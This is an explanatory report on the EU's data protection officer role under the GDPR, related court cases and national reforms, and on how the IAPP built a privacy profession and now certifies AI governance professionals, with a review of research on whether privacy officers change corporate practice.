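# Data protection officers and the IAPP as a precedent for an AI governance profession

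## What a data protection officer is and how the law protects the role

European Union law requires certain organisations to appoint a data protection officer (DPO), an expert who advises on and monitors their handling of personal data. The organisation chooses and pays the DPO, but it may not tell the DPO how to do the job or punish the DPO for doing it. People who plan oversight of AI look to this role because it is a working example of what many of them want, a critic inside the company who can see decisions before they are final and whom the company cannot easily silence.

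The rules are in the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), which has applied since May 2018. Article 4 defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person, such as a name or a location trail that leads back to someone. The controller is the person or body that determines, alone or with others, the "purposes and means" of processing personal data, or why and how to use them. A processor handles data on a controller's behalf, as a payroll firm does for its clients.

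Several other roles resemble a DPO's. A chief privacy officer (CPO) is a senior manager whom a company chooses to put in charge of privacy. A CPO can set policy and approve products, but has none of the DPO's statutory duties or protection. A company lawyer acts in the company's interest and on its instructions, whereas a DPO takes no instructions on data protection and must cooperate with the regulator. An outside auditor examines the organisation against set criteria and leaves after reporting, whereas a DPO stays, and the organisation must involve them early. One person can hold more than one of these roles, and many of the legal disputes arise from this overlap.

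### From German law to the GDPR

Germany's first Federal Data Protection Act, of 1977, required private firms to appoint a data protection officer if at least five employees worked permanently on automated processing of personal data, or at least twenty on manual processing. The act already contained much of the present European rule. The officer reported directly to the owner or the board, applied their expertise without instructions, and was not to be penalized for doing so.

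The EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive gave other countries the option of adopting the role. Controllers normally had to notify a national regulator before they began automated processing. Article 18 allowed member states to simplify or waive that requirement if the controller appointed an official to check independently that the organisation followed the law and to keep a register of its processing. The GDPR repealed the directive, ended the general duty to notify and required certain kinds of organisation throughout the EU to appoint a data protection officer.

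### What Articles 37 to 39 require

The European Union set out who needs a DPO in Article 37. A controller or processor must appoint one if:

- it is a public authority or body, other than a court acting in its judicial capacity;
- its core activities require regular and systematic monitoring of people on a large scale; or
- its core activities consist of large-scale processing of sensitive data (health, religion and sexual orientation are examples) or of data about criminal convictions and offences.

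The law sets no numerical threshold for "large scale". The Article 29 Working Party, the body in which national regulators coordinated before 2018, gave examples of when an organisation needs a DPO in its 2017 guidelines. A hospital needs one because its core activity is care, which it cannot provide safely without health records. Payroll does not trigger the duty by itself because it is a supporting task. Headcount is not one of the criteria, so a ten-person company that tracks the movements of a million phones may need a DPO while a large steelworks does not. Member states can add their own triggers, as Germany has done.

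The DPO must have expert knowledge of data protection law and practice and be able to carry out the tasks in Article 39. The regulation does not require an exam, licence or certificate as proof. The DPO may be an employee or an outside contractor, and a corporate group may share one DPO if every establishment can easily reach that person.

Article 38 sets out how an organisation must treat its DPO. The organisation must involve the DPO properly and in good time in every issue that concerns personal data. It must provide the resources needed for the DPO's tasks, access to the data and the processing, and the means to keep the DPO's expertise current. It may not tell the DPO how to perform these tasks, or dismiss or penalise the DPO for performing them. The DPO reports directly to the highest level of management, and people whose data the organisation holds can contact the DPO directly. The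 DPO may have other duties as long as they create no conflict of interests.

The tasks in Article 39 are a minimum:

- inform and advise the organisation, and the staff who process data, about their legal obligations;
- monitor compliance with data protection law and with the organisation's own policies, including staff training and audits;
- advise, on request, on data protection impact assessments (the analysis an organisation must make before high-risk processing) and monitor how it carries them out;
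- cooperate with the regulator and act as its contact point.

The DPO has access, a hearing at the top and some job security, but no veto. Management can proceed against the DPO's advice. The Working Party recommended that management record its reasons for doing so, but only as good practice. Article 39 also does not require the DPO to report the employer's breaches to the regulator.

### Who pays when the organisation breaks the law

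An organisation remains responsible for its own compliance after it appoints a DPO. Article 24 of the GDPR requires the organisation, as controller, to ensure that its processing complies with the regulation and to be able to demonstrate this. The Working Party's guidelines state that DPOs are not personally responsible for their organisation's non-compliance. A careless DPO may still have to answer to the employer under national employment or contract law. This arrangement seems fair, since a person who cannot stop a decision would otherwise carry the penalty for it.

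Under Article 83, an organisation that breaches Articles 37 to 39 can be fined up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Such breaches include failing to appoint a DPO, giving the DPO too few resources, and appointing someone with a conflict of interests. The maximum doubles to €20 million or 4% for breaches of the basic principles of processing or of individuals' rights.

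### Dismissal and conflict of interests in court

The ban on dismissal protects DPOs less than it first appears to. LH was both head of legal affairs and DPO at the German company Leistritz AG. In July 2018 the company gave LH notice, saying that a restructuring would outsource both roles, according to the law firm Wiggin's *Court of Justice of European Union rules on national laws*. German law lets an employer dismiss a DPO only for just cause, and the German courts held that a restructuring did not qualify. Leistritz appealed, and the Federal Labour Court asked the EU's highest court whether the GDPR allows a national rule that strict.

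In *Leistritz* (2022), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that national law may require just cause for dismissing a DPO, provided that the rule does not undermine the GDPR's aims, as it would if it kept an incompetent DPO in post. The GDPR's own protection is narrower. Article 38 forbids dismissing DPOs for performing their tasks, but it does not regulate the employment relationship in general, so a company that closes the post for genuine business reasons does not breach it. In a country without a just-cause rule, a DPO who suspects that a restructuring is a pretext has to contest the employer's motives.

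The leading case on conflicts of interest involved X-FAB Dresden, a German chip maker. An employee known in court papers as FC had worked there since 1993 and chaired the works council, which employees elect to represent them. From June 2015, FC was also DPO for X-FAB, its parent company and the parent's other German subsidiaries, according to SCL's *CJEU rules on dismissal of a data protection officer under the GDPR* (2023). The companies later removed FC as DPO, arguing that one person could not hold both posts.

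The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (Sixth Chamber)* (2023) sets out the current test. A conflict of interests may exist where a DPO's other duties would involve determining the objectives and methods of processing personal data for the controller or its processor. The national court decides case by case, considering all the relevant circumstances, particularly the organisation's structure, rules and internal policies. Simmons & Simmons' *The CJEU Judgment on DPO’s Dismissal & Conflicts of Interest* (2023) states the test in the GDPR's own terms, "purposes and means". The controller is by definition whoever decides these, so a DPO who decided them would be checking their own decisions.

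When the case returned to Germany, the Federal Labour Court upheld FC's removal in June 2023. It held that a works council chair typically cannot also serve as DPO, because the council decides which employee data to request from the employer and how to use them. A works council chair is about as independent of management as an employee can be, but the law also requires that DPOs not review decisions they helped make.

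Regulators had applied much the same idea before the court's ruling. In April 2020 the Belgian Data Protection Authority fined a company €50,000 because its DPO also headed the compliance, risk management and internal audit departments. Although these are all control functions, the authority reasoned that the head of a department is responsible for how it uses personal data, so nobody independent was left to check these three departments. The conflict was more obvious in a Berlin case. In September 2022 the regulator there announced a fine of €525,000 against an e-commerce subsidiary whose DPO was managing director of two companies that processed data on the subsidiary's behalf.

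A strict reading of the Belgian decision would bar nearly every department head from serving as DPO. The Court of Justice's case-by-case approach is less restrictive, and should allow a small firm's DPO to hold another job that involves no decisions about the use of data. Few senior posts are compatible with the role. The Working Party's guidelines list chief executives and heads of marketing, human resources and IT among the likely conflicts. A CPO with real authority over how the company uses data would have the same conflict, so a company that wants both a powerful CPO and a lawful DPO generally needs two people.

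### The mandate in late 2026

Articles 37 to 39 remain in force across the EU. The attempts to cut the mandate back have come from national governments.

Britain kept the GDPR in domestic law when it left the EU, but its government then tried to abolish the DPO role. The Data Protection and Digital Information Bill, introduced in 2022, would have replaced the DPO with a "senior responsible individual", a member of senior management whom only public bodies and organisations engaged in high-risk processing would have to designate. Oversight would have moved from an independent adviser to an accountable manager. The bill lapsed when Parliament dissolved for the 2024 election, and the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 left the DPO in place. Article 37 remains in the British version of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), which the official legislation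 website shows as current to 11 July 2026.

Germany, where the office began, may soon require fewer organisations to have a DPO. Section 38 of its Federal Data Protection Act goes beyond the GDPR by requiring one in any private organisation where at least 20 people are constantly engaged in automated processing. Private organisations of any size also need one if their processing calls for an impact assessment, or if they process data commercially to pass them on or for market or opinion research. DataGuidance's *Germany* (2024) records that legislative committees recommended repealing the section in March 2024. The chancellor and the state premiers agreed in December 2025 to drop the national duty, and the interior ministry has now drafted the repeal. According to de lege data's *Bürokratieabbau per Hintertür* (2026), a post on a German data protection law blog, the draft of 27 November 2026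 would remove all of these national requirements from 1 January 2028 and leave only the GDPR's own. The ministry put the change in a bill on administrative procedure and did not mention it in the official announcement.

The government presents the repeal as a cut in bureaucracy. The argument has some merit, because a headcount measures the size of an office, and 20 people who use customer software all day may pose little risk. The DPOs' professional association replies in BvD's *Die Rolle der Datenschutzbeauftragten (DSB) stärken* (2025) that companies would save nothing, because their legal duties stay the same, management alone is responsible for meeting them, and it will end up paying lawyers for the advice. The association is defending its members' jobs, but the conference of German data protection regulators, whose members have no such jobs to protect, also opposes abolishing company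 DPOs, according to Inside Privacy's *German government proposes GDPR reform to shift responsibility to manufacturers*. De lege data expects many firms to conclude, wrongly, that without a DPO they have no data protection duties. Regulators may be slow to correct them, since Dachwitz's *Bundesregierung will Länder beim Datenschutz entmachten* (2026) reports that rising numbers of complaints already leave the German authorities little time for inspections on their own initiative.

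The draft would also narrow the rule at issue in the Leistritz case. An employed DPO would keep the special protection from dismissal only where EU law itself requires the appointment, and the draft contains no transitional arrangement for DPOs already in post. Companies could still appoint a DPO voluntarily, but Articles 37 to 39 would then bind them in full. A voluntary DPO would therefore have the GDPR's protection against retaliation but not Germany's just-cause rule.

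The EU is considering changes to the GDPR through the Digital Omnibus, a package the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to simplify the EU's digital laws. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, a law firm's summary, lists amendments on the definition of personal data, the reuse of data for new purposes, automated decisions and the reporting of breaches, but none to the DPO articles. The member states' governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that they want to keep the existing definition of personal data and change the rules on cookies and AI training. They will next negotiate with the European Parliament.

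The omnibus could still reduce the number of organisations that must appoint a DPO, without amending Article 37, by narrowing the scope of the GDPR. In *DE's comments on GDPR/P2B* (2026), submitted in March, the German government asked for a way to exclude small and medium-sized enterprises, low-risk processing and some non-commercial activities. Organisations outside the scope would have no GDPR duties, including the duty to appoint a DPO. The leaders of Germany's governing parties backed the idea in July 2026 and promised to press for it in Brussels. According to Dachwitz (2026), in *Schwarz-Rot will 99 Prozent der deutschen Unternehmen vom Datenschutz ausnehmen*, it would exempt 99% of German companies. The German cabinet's plan for reforming data protection supervision, adopted on 2 December 2026, does not include it.

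## How the IAPP built a privacy profession and extended it to AI

The GDPR does not specify how a DPO should prove their expertise. The International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), an American membership body, has sold certificates of privacy expertise since 2004. No law requires anyone to hold them, but they matter because employers ask for them. The IAPP is now trying to create the same demand for certificates in AI governance.

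Sociologists use the term professionalisation for the process by which an occupation acquires a shared body of knowledge, training, credentials, a membership body and rules of conduct. In medicine and law, the state supports this process by barring people without a licence from practising. Privacy has no licence, so the IAPP's version of professionalisation depends on the job market.

### From officers' club to examining body

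The IAPP began in 2000 as the Privacy Officers Association. It merged with a competitor, the Association of Corporate Privacy Officers, in 2002 and took its present name in 2003. Replacing "officers" with "professionals" opened it to the lawyers, analysts and engineers who worked on privacy without running a privacy office. The IAPP launched its first certification, the Certified Information Privacy Professional (CIPP), in 2004. The CIPP tests knowledge of privacy law and now comes in versions for Asia, Canada, China, Europe and the United States. The IAPP later added the CIPM, for managers who run privacy programmes, and the CIPT, for technologists who build privacy into products.

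The association defines the job through its exams. According to the IAPP's candidate handbook (2025), a board of practitioners surveys people in the field and turns their answers into a "body of knowledge", a list of topics that every exam question must come from. The board revises the list every year, and 10% to 15% of the exam changes with it. Courses and textbooks follow the same list, so people who have never met learn much the same account of what a privacy manager does. Members also meet at annual conferences and in more than 160 local chapters. Regular salary surveys show employers the going rate and give members some idea of what another certificate might be worth.

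The rules of conduct are thin by comparison. Everyone who takes an exam signs a code promising to act honestly and courteously, describe their qualifications truthfully, keep their knowledge current and follow the IAPP's policies. The code imposes no duty to the people whose data an employer holds, and no duty to refuse or report unlawful work. The IAPP can revoke a certificate for misconduct, but the person who loses it can still work in the privacy field. Candidates must also promise not to contribute to any competing certification for three years after the exam.

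In August 2015 the IAPP gained accreditation, the official recognition that an organisation is competent to certify, test or audit. The IAPP (2015) announced that the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) had accredited the CIPM, the CIPT and the American and European versions of the CIPP under ISO/IEC 17024, the international standard for bodies that certify people. The standard requires teaching to be separate from examining. The IAPP's *Certification FAQs* explain that instructors know the topics but cannot see the questions. In October 2018 ANSI joined an international recognition agreement. *ANSI's gold standard goes global*, an article by Hulefeld on the IAPP's own site, said this turned the certificates into "virtual passports". The phrase oversells them a little, because an accreditor checks how an association sets, runs and marks its exams, but not how well certificate holders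 do their jobs.

The IAPP is a not-for-profit, though American tax law classes it with trade associations rather than charities. In 2018, the year the GDPR took effect, it brought in $42.5 million, spent $30.0 million and employed 178 people. It sells membership (now $295 a year), exams, courses, textbooks and conference places, so its income rises with the number of people who think they need to qualify. The IAPP describes itself as "policy neutral" on its *About* page, but an association can take no side on what a law should require and still have a strong interest in more jobs for specialists. That interest is relevant to the numbers below, because the best-known estimates of how many DPOs Europe needs, and has, come from the IAPP.

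### How much of the growth came from the GDPR

Membership passed 50,000 in May 2019, a year after the GDPR began to apply, but the earlier figures make it harder to credit the regulation with that growth. The growth rates in this table are simple averages calculated from the IAPP's rounded totals.

| Year | IAPP members | Average growth per year since the previous figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | over 6,500 | |
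| 2012 | 10,000 | 24% |
| 2017 | about 30,000 | 25% |
| 2019 | over 50,000 | 29% |
| 2025 | over 90,000 | about 10% |

The European Commission proposed the GDPR in January 2012. IAPP membership was already growing by about 24% a year around then, and it grew almost as fast until 2017. Two more years at that pace would have brought the association to 46,000 or 47,000 members in 2019. By this rough estimate, the GDPR's arrival explains only a few thousand of the 20,000 members gained between 2017 and 2019.

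This estimate probably understates the GDPR's effect. Companies started hiring for the GDPR before it applied, so the 2017 figure already reflects some of that hiring. Growth of 24% a year also rarely lasts. It slowed after 2019, and might have slowed sooner without a large new law. Still, the IAPP had more than quadrupled in size in seven years, so it did not owe its existence to a European mandate.

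The United States, where the IAPP started, has no general duty to appoint a DPO. Its federal health privacy rules have required hospitals and insurers to designate a privacy official since 2003, and more than 20 states now have comprehensive privacy laws. European law also matters there, mostly as a subject privacy staff need to know. *Who Governs Data in the AI Era* (Yener, Hassan and Bashir, 2026) counted the regulations named in 1,143 American privacy job advertisements. The GDPR had the most mentions, with 594, compared with 525 for the federal health privacy law.

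The two figures in circulation for DPOs count different things. In 2016 the IAPP projected that the GDPR would require at least 75,000 DPO posts worldwide. In 2019 it published "Study: An Estimated 500k Organizations Have Registered DPOs across Europe", by Caitlin Fennessy. Yener and colleagues cite this article for the number of privacy professionals in Europe, but its title shows that the figure counts organisations. The number of DPOs must be lower, because organisations can share one. The two figures would be consistent if the average DPO served about seven organisations, which seems high but possible.

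These registrations are the clearest evidence of the mandate's effect, since the GDPR obliges organisations to give the regulator their DPO's contact details. Some of the posts predated the GDPR, however, as German firms had been appointing DPOs since the 1970s. The IAPP had some 50,000 members worldwide in 2019, so it cannot have included most European DPOs unless the average DPO served well over ten organisations. Not every member has passed an exam, either. The IAPP says more than 41,000 people hold at least one of its certifications, which is less than half its current membership.

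### The AI governance certificate

The IAPP opened an AI Governance Center in May 2023, published a first body of knowledge in June and held the first exam on 4 April 2024, at its Global Privacy Summit in Washington. When the IAPP (2024) announced the exam, its president, J. Trevor Hughes, called it the next step in "the large-scale professionalization of AI governance". The exam came eleven months after the centre opened, which was faster than in privacy, where the association had existed for about four years before it set an exam.

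People who pass become Artificial Intelligence Governance Professionals (AIGP). The IAPP's *AIGP Candidate Handbook* (2024) lists compliance, risk and legal staff among the intended candidates, along with data scientists, project managers and social scientists. The body of knowledge originally had seven domains, which the IAPP condensed to four in February 2025. Version 2.1, in force since February 2026, keeps those four:

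- the foundations of AI governance, including what AI is, why it needs governing and what policies an organisation should have;
- the laws, standards and frameworks that apply to AI, from existing privacy law to AI-specific statutes;
- governing development, from design and training data to release and monitoring;
- governing deployment and use, including whether to deploy a system at all and how to assess it.

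The exam has 100 multiple-choice questions, some of them attached to case studies. Candidates get three hours, including an optional 15-minute break, and can take it at a test centre or at home with a remote proctor. Fifteen of the questions do not count towards the score, according to Training Camp's *The Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional Certification Explained* (2026), a guide from a company that sells preparation courses. Scores run from 100 to 500, and the pass mark is 300. An exam board decides how many correct answers a competent candidate should manage, and the IAPP converts that number to a score of 300, so the pass mark does not mean 60% of answers correct. Anyone who fails can pay for another attempt a week later.

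The AIGP has no prerequisites. The IAPP's *AIGP Study Guide* (2026) recommends at least 30 hours of study. The exam costs $649 for members and $799 for others. To keep the certificate, a holder must earn 20 continuing education credits in each two-year term and either pay $250 per term or stay a member. Conferences, courses, reading and writing all count toward the credits. A non-member who also buys the official textbook for $95 therefore spends $1,144 for the first two years.

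It is unclear how many people hold the AIGP. The IAPP's total of 41,000 covers all its certifications. The figure of over 4,000 in the 2024 announcement is the number of people who had signed up for the training before anyone had taken the exam.

Passing the exam shows that someone has learned the vocabulary, knows roughly which laws apply and can pick out sensible practice from a list of options. One sample question in the study guide asks for the primary purpose of an AI impact assessment, and the options cover a system's potential benefits and harms, its return on investment, its computing needs and its design components. Most careful readers could answer that without studying. The real exam may well be harder, but no multiple-choice exam can show that a person has ever carried out an impact assessment, could find the fault in a model's test results, or would tell a chief executive to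 delay a launch. The study guide claims "a fundamental understanding of AI governance", which is fair. But the IAPP's general handbook states that the certificate demonstrates that a person "can ensure safety and trust" in AI development and deployment, which a multiple-choice exam cannot establish.

The IAPP does require experience for its Fellow of Information Privacy designation, along with two certificates and references from three peers. Applicants must have spent three years in a job at least half devoted to privacy. An AIGP can count as one of the certificates, but the IAPP has no equivalent requirement for experience in AI governance. The AIGP also lacks outside accreditation. The IAPP's *ANAB Accreditation* page, named after the standards institute's accreditation board, lists the same four privacy credentials as in 2015. The IAPP says it runs the AIGP under the same policies as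 these, which may be true, but no accreditor has confirmed it.

### Where employers put the work

Yener and colleagues at the University of Illinois studied job advertisements that give some idea of how employers viewed the new certificate. They collected 2,254 American postings from LinkedIn and Indeed between June and August 2025. They kept the 1,143 with a privacy-related search term in the title and privacy duties in the description, then used software to search the text for skills, laws and credentials.

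The CIPP appeared 373 times in the postings, the CIPM 251 times and the CIPT 169 times. If each mention is a separate posting, about a third of the postings mentioned the CIPP, a high share for a certificate that no law requires. The AIGP appeared only 16 times, but it was little more than a year old that summer, while the CIPP was two decades old, so the low count may reflect its age more than employers' opinion of it. AI was mentioned in 51% of postings and appeared in 68 job titles. Some employers had added it to an existing title, as with "Global Privacy Counsel, AI Governance".

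Yener and colleagues conclude that organisations often add AI governance to privacy jobs. The IAPP's surveys also suggest this. In its 2024 survey, which they cite, 55% of privacy functions were directly responsible for AI governance. The job postings cannot show whether a separate AI governance occupation is forming, because the researchers selected only privacy jobs. An advertisement for a "head of AI governance" with no privacy term in the title would have been excluded. The researchers acknowledge this limitation. They also had no comparison group of other professional jobs, and by 2025 advertisements for many kinds of office work may have mentioned AI about as often.

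Between January and July 2026, the IAPP gathered public job profiles from several regions and industries that explicitly called for AI governance work, whatever the job title. Casovan, who runs the AI Governance Center, combined these profiles with four years of IAPP surveys in *AI Governance Skills Framework*, published in September 2026. The framework sorts the work into eight types: policy, governance, technical, product, ethics, risk, legal and assurance. Casovan found no single role that covers them all. Different organisations give the same tasks to different people, and the duties of product, legal, engineering and policy teams overlap.

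This finding is candid, because the IAPP sells one general certificate for the whole field. An engineer who tests models and a lawyer who reads statutes have little daily work in common, and it is hard to see how one 100-question exam could qualify both. One possible reply is that they need a shared vocabulary to work together, and that privacy was also a mixture of trades. It still is. Yener and colleagues found 22 families of job title, and the most common, privacy counsel, accounted for only 59 postings. Privacy professionals do different jobs but share an association and a set of exams. However, they could organise those exams around a recognisable body of privacy law, while AI governance draws on a wider and less settled mixture of law, engineering and ethics. Casovan hopes to map the eight types to an outside skills standard later, but writes that the market has to mature first.

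### ISACA's competing credentials

The IAPP also has a larger competitor in ISACA, an association with roots in the auditing of computer systems, which has more than 185,000 members and has issued credentials for decades. ISACA divides AI work by specialism, with certificates called Advanced in AI Audit (AAIA) and Advanced in AI Security Management (AAISM), both launched in 2025, and Advanced in AI Risk (AAIR), launched in April 2026. *AI Training Critical as Governance Challenges Grow* (Maundrill, 2026) reports that a fourth certificate, in AI governance, is accepting applications for its trial phase and should launch in early 2027. Chris Dimitriadis, ISACA's chief global strategy officer, described it as an "umbrella" over the other three specialisms. It would compete directly with the AIGP.

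ISACA also differs from the IAPP in who it thinks should qualify. Its AI security certificate is for people who already hold one of two established security certifications, and its risk certificate also requires an existing credential (ISACA, *New AAIR credential equips IT risk professionals to govern, assess and manage*). ISACA is adding AI to existing professions, while the IAPP lets a newcomer in after 30 hours of study. ISACA's approach gives an employer more evidence about the person, but the IAPP's brings in people with unusual backgrounds, whom a field this young may need.

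Like the IAPP, ISACA publishes surveys that show a need for what it sells. In its 2025 poll of more than 3,000 people who work in fields such as security, audit and risk, 32% said their organisation gave no employees AI training. That is a real gap, but the poll does not show that certificates close it. Employers hiring for AI governance in 2027 will have at least two general certificates to choose from.

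## Whether privacy officers change what companies do

An employer can appoint a DPO, pay for the certificates and go on using personal data as before. Researchers disagree about how often that happens, and their evidence comes mostly from interviews. *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground* (Bamberger and Mulligan, 2011) found that privacy officers at leading American companies had helped shift attention from consent forms to what customers expect. *Privacy Law's False Promise* (Waldman, 2020) found that sincere privacy staff produced paperwork that often protected the company more than its customers.

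### Officers with influence

Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan, both professors at Berkeley, wanted to explain why large companies were hiring CPOs and spending heavily on privacy when American privacy law was a patchwork of narrow statutes with no dedicated regulator. They interviewed CPOs whom peers had identified as industry leaders. Waldman counts nine, all at multinational corporations.

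Their explanation starts with vague law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, polices "unfair and deceptive" business practices, and it came to apply those words to the handling of personal data. Companies could not tell from the statute what the FTC would call unfair next year, so they had to follow the agency's settlements, campaigners' complaints, the press and their customers' mood. State laws that made companies disclose data breaches added to the pressure. CPOs also compared notes through professional associations, so they could tell a chief executive what regulators were likely to object to and what competitors were already doing. On this account, the vagueness gave CPOs their influence, because a company that can meet its duties with a checklist has little need for a senior person to interpret them.

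Bamberger and Mulligan then took the same questions to Europe. *Privacy in Europe* (2013) reports first results from interviews and questionnaires with privacy officers, regulators and others in Germany, Spain and France. Their book *Privacy on the Ground* (2015) adds Britain and the United States and draws on over 100 interviews, some with engineers at the same firms.

Bamberger and Mulligan summed up the results in an interview with Daniel Solove, an American law professor. The leading German and American firms had the strongest practices, and their privacy officers were senior and took part in strategy. In France, privacy officers held lower posts. They had little to interpret because regulators had traditionally decided what privacy meant. Spanish officers spent their time on compliance and government relations and had little contact with the business units. French and Spanish firms generally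 described a "check-the-box" operation. British privacy leads also came from lower management.

All four European countries were applying the same 1995 directive, so its text cannot explain the differences. A legal duty to appoint an officer cannot explain them either, since Germany had one and the United States had no general one. Bamberger and Mulligan point to how firms organised privacy work. In the strongest firms, privacy was on the board's agenda, and people with privacy expertise worked inside the product teams. A "boundary-spanning" officer led this work, dealing regularly with regulators, campaigners and peers and bringing their concerns back into the company.

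Bamberger and Mulligan use Yahoo as an example. In 2004 the company gave the Chinese government information that identified the journalist Shi Tao, who went to prison. Several years later it fought in a secret court against the US National Security Agency's demands for customer data. They argue that the law had not changed in between, but that Yahoo had given its privacy staff more power and money. Yahoo had also been through lawsuits and a humiliating congressional hearing. The humiliation may explain the court fight just as well as the changes to the privacy staff do, or it may explain both the fight and those changes.

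Bamberger and Mulligan interviewed American privacy officers whom peers had picked for being good at the job, so the interviews show what a privacy officer can achieve in favourable conditions and are a poor guide to the average one. The officers were also describing their own success, although the interviews with engineers and regulators provide some check. The practices that Bamberger and Mulligan call robust are mostly ways of organising work. A position close to the board is probably useful, but it is not evidence that a company collected less data or lost less of it.

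Nokia and Intel were among the funders of the European research, and the IAPP and its president helped with it. This support may not have biased the research, but the finding that professional networks make privacy law work is favorable to the IAPP, which is such a network.

### How companies come to define the law

Waldman's explanation comes from Lauren Edelman, a scholar of law and society who studied employment discrimination in the United States. Edelman used the term legal endogeneity for law that takes its meaning from the organisations it is supposed to regulate. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act bans discrimination by employers but does not define it. Personnel managers and company lawyers had to decide what the ban required. They treated it as a risk that employees would sue, and responded with written policies, training, diversity offices and internal complaint procedures.

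Judges then gave these structures legal weight. In 1998 the Supreme Court allowed employers to defend themselves against some harassment claims by showing that they had taken reasonable care and that the employee had unreasonably failed to use the available procedures. Edelman found that courts first mentioned such structures in passing, later treated them as relevant, and eventually sometimes took their existence as proof that an employer had not discriminated, even if the structures were ineffective.

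Waldman argues that privacy law is going the same way, again starting from a vague duty. The GDPR requires data protection "by design and by default", and nobody is quite sure what that means in practice. The FTC has faulted companies for not giving customers "adequate" notice, but it has never defined the term.

Staff then recast the duty as a risk to the company. The privacy professionals and lawyers whom Waldman questioned at two industry conferences all knew that "risk" in the GDPR means risk to the people whose data a company holds. But one deputy general counsel said many programmes they had seen were really about fines, lawsuits and bad publicity.

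The next step is to produce something visible, such as a policy, a template or a log. Eleven of the thirteen compliance professionals Waldman interviewed on this point agreed with an executive who said, "we document everything so we have a log when someone comes after us." A former Google employee recalled a manager saying that "privacy checked the boxes, so we can go ahead."

Finally, regulators and courts accept visible measures as compliance. Waldman's best example comes from Google's 2011 settlement with the FTC, which required an outside assessor to examine the company's privacy programme roughly every two years. In the first report, the assessor concluded that Google had a process for identifying privacy risks. In the redacted public version, the evidence for this is Google's own answers to the assessor's questions.

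The result is symbolic compliance, meaning policies, training and paperwork that appear to obey a law without achieving its purpose. Waldman accepts that symbols can do some good, since a policy that managers take seriously may change how people behave. Critics use the harsher phrase "compliance theatre" when a company puts on symbolic compliance for regulators, customers or staff. The phrase suggests that somebody knows it is a show, but Waldman's later research gives reason to doubt that most of the people involved know this.

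### The form with every box marked "no"

Waldman's *Industry Unbound* (2021) draws on nearly four years of fieldwork, mostly in and around technology companies. Waldman interviewed and surveyed people, read internal procedures, and watched products being designed. Paul Ohm's 2022 review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, reports 125 interviews.

The clearest example is the impact assessment, which Waldman told Solove two companies had reduced to a small chart that engineers kept on their desks. One company told its engineers to "just check 'no'" in every box, so the form recorded no privacy risks whatever they were building. The privacy staff and lawyers who had written the form said they had to make things easy for engineers who did not understand privacy. Such a company could give a regulator a completed assessment for every product, but the assessments would contain no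 information about the products' privacy risks.

In a less absurd and perhaps more typical case, Waldman spent over a week with the privacy team of a medium-sized technology company. Its members had broad ideas about what privacy was, but nearly everything they wrote was about giving users choices. Their "comprehensive" review of the company's products covered only privacy policies, consent buttons and cookie settings.

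Waldman blames the organisation more than the people. Managers set the privacy team's agenda, control its budget and keep it away from product design, until the narrow version of the job feels normal. Ohm highlights what Waldman calls the "access trap", in which privacy staff save their objections for the most important issues because people who object too often stop getting invited to meetings. A former CPO whom Waldman interviewed for the 2020 article described the same problem: "We really serve two masters: the regulators and our bosses."

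### Replies to Waldman

Solove accepts that the faults are real but considers privacy programmes "generally a good thing". In their interview, Solove asked Waldman whether the programmes are inherently hollow, or only when companies run them badly. Waldman replied that the approach itself is flawed, and could see no way for an internal programme to hold a company to account. The 2020 article was less pessimistic, and proposed making outside audits properly independent and judging managers by whether their products collect less data.

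The examples support the milder view at least as well. An engineer can tick "no" in every box only if nobody checks the form against the product, and a regulator or an independent auditor could check. Solove has a stake in the question because he sells privacy training and co-organises a conference for the profession, where Waldman recruited interviewees.

Other scholars doubt that the law is as vague as Waldman claims. Margot Kaminski argues that the GDPR's broad terms become clear when read together with regulators' guidance. Solove and Woodrow Hartzog argue that lawyers can piece together the FTC's standards from its past settlements. Waldman answers that the FTC averages only about ten privacy cases a year, and that companies adopt their own reading of a new law long before a court interprets it.

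The evidence is weakest for the final step, deference, and Waldman says the process is incomplete. Some of the examples are evidence against deference. The FTC mentioned the retailer Toysmart's privacy seal in a complaint against Toysmart, so the seal had not protected the company. It faulted another firm, ValueClick, for falling short of industry security standards. The Belgian and Berlin regulators fined companies because their DPOs had conflicts of interest.

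A later Waldman article, *Privacy, Practice, and Performance*, makes a better case with evidence from legislatures. American lawmakers introduced more than fifty comprehensive privacy bills in three years, and most of them combined individual rights with the internal procedures that companies already use. Waldman thinks lawmakers have grown so used to these procedures that they now take them for privacy law itself. They may also have just copied the GDPR and California's statute.

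Waldman's sample also has problems. Many interviewees came from conferences or through other interviewees, although Waldman tried to reduce the bias by also recruiting at engineering events and through mailing lists. Unlike Bamberger and Mulligan's sample, it was not limited to people with a reputation for success, but it cannot show how common the empty forms are. Even the "eleven of thirteen" figure is ambiguous, because the GDPR requires companies to keep records, and a conscientious privacy officer might well have agreed with the remark.

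### Whether the two accounts conflict

Ohm calls Waldman's book a "respectful corrective" to the earlier research, but much of what the two projects found could be true of the same company. Bamberger and Mulligan focused on the most senior privacy officers. Waldman spent more time with engineers and ordinary privacy staff, and had found in previous work that some engineers made privacy decisions case by case, with a narrower idea of privacy than the CPO's. A CPO may have influence with the board and honestly believe that the programme works while the engineers are ticking "no".

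The studies also covered different years and companies. Bamberger and Mulligan finished before the GDPR applied, whereas Waldman conducted interviews while companies were preparing for it and buying software to document their compliance. Waldman also concentrated on technology companies, many of which earn their money from personal data. Following a privacy officer's advice presumably costs a manufacturer less than it costs a company that sells targeted advertising.

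Bamberger and Mulligan found symbolic compliance in France and Spain, in the form of box-ticking, and attributed it to conditions that a country can change. By 2021, Waldman attributed it to the profit motive, which is much harder to change.

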